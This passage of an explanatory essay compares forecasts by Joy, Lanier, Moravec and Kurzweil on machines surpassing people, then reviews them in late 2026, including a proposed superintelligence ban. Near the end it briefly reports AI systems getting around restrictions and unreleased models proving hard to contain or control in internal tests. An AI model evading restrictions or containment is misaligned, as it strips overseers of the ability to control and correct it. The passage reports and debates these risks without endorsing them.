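Joy's model for relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the 1972 treaty that followed. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Joy knew that checking compliance would be hard, and harder for technologies with obvious commercial uses. He thought inspectors would need access to private companies and computer networks, which would reduce privacy and put trade secrets at risk. Scientists would also need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report violations. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply that later appeared on Kurzweil's website, called his thoughts on relinquishment "unrealistic".

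The computer scientist Jaron Lanier doubted the forecasts themselves. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, he argued that people who expect computers to become masters of the physical world "have confused ideal computers with real computers". Real software is brittle, and faster chips had not made programmers much better at writing it. Lanier thought bad software would keep superintelligent machines from arriving. Joy, who had also struggled with unreliable software throughout his career, feared that the machines would arrive anyway and that their software would be just as bad.

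| | Will machines surpass people, and when? | What becomes of people? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georges | Yes, fairly soon; year unknown | Partnership, perhaps a merged mind; fate of those who don't merge unknown | Think before building (Evans's reading) or adapt to machine rule (Hocutt's); view on a ban unknown |
| Moravec | Yes, well before 2050 | Comfortable retirement, then replacement | Tax and regulate robot industries, and accept machines as heirs |
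| Kurzweil | Yes, within decades; $1,000 buys a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2029 | They merge with machines by 2099 | Continue, and manage the dangers |
| Joy | Possibly, from about 2030 | Possible extinction, or loss of their humanity | Relinquish the most dangerous technologies |

### The forecasts in late 2026

Moravec, now 77 and retired, gave *New York Magazine* a rare interview in 2026, and he has not abandoned his forecast. Handley's *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he finds progress even faster than he expected. *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports his view more modestly, as being that progress is broadly on track.

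Moravec was less accurate about the order of events. In 1999 he expected robots to acquire the abilities of a lizard, a mouse and a monkey before they could reason like people. He expected person-sized robots to be dusting and taking out the rubbish by 2010. Instead, machines learned to converse first. Neural networks passed Turing's test before Kurzweil's date of 2029, and Moravec told his interviewer that he had been astonished to see them pass it. But Huxiu reports that only his latest robot vacuum cleaner does what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

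Moravec also expected programmers to write a machine's motives into it in detail. Developers instead trained neural networks, which avoided much of Lanier's objection because nobody had to write the networks' abilities by hand. This also undermined Moravec's picture of machines as dutiful children. Moravec now doubts that people can control such systems, citing the ways they already get around restrictions, but he still thinks people will have to make way for them.

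Others want to stop them, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which revives Joy's proposal for AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. It has not become law. Joy foresaw that a ban is harder to enforce when forbidden work closely resembles permitted work, and Reason's headline suggests the same difficulty. An American law would also leave other countries free to continue, so it would not by itself answer Moravec's argument from competition.

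In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Kaczynski's passage included an earlier version of that fear, in which the machines stay under human control but only a tiny elite controls them.

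On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Like the Hugging Face break-in, the report supports Georges's worry that machines might not serve their makers' purposes. It does not support the claim that resistance is futile, because people at these companies are still deciding whether to release the models and train more. Anthropic told Axios that it may slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.
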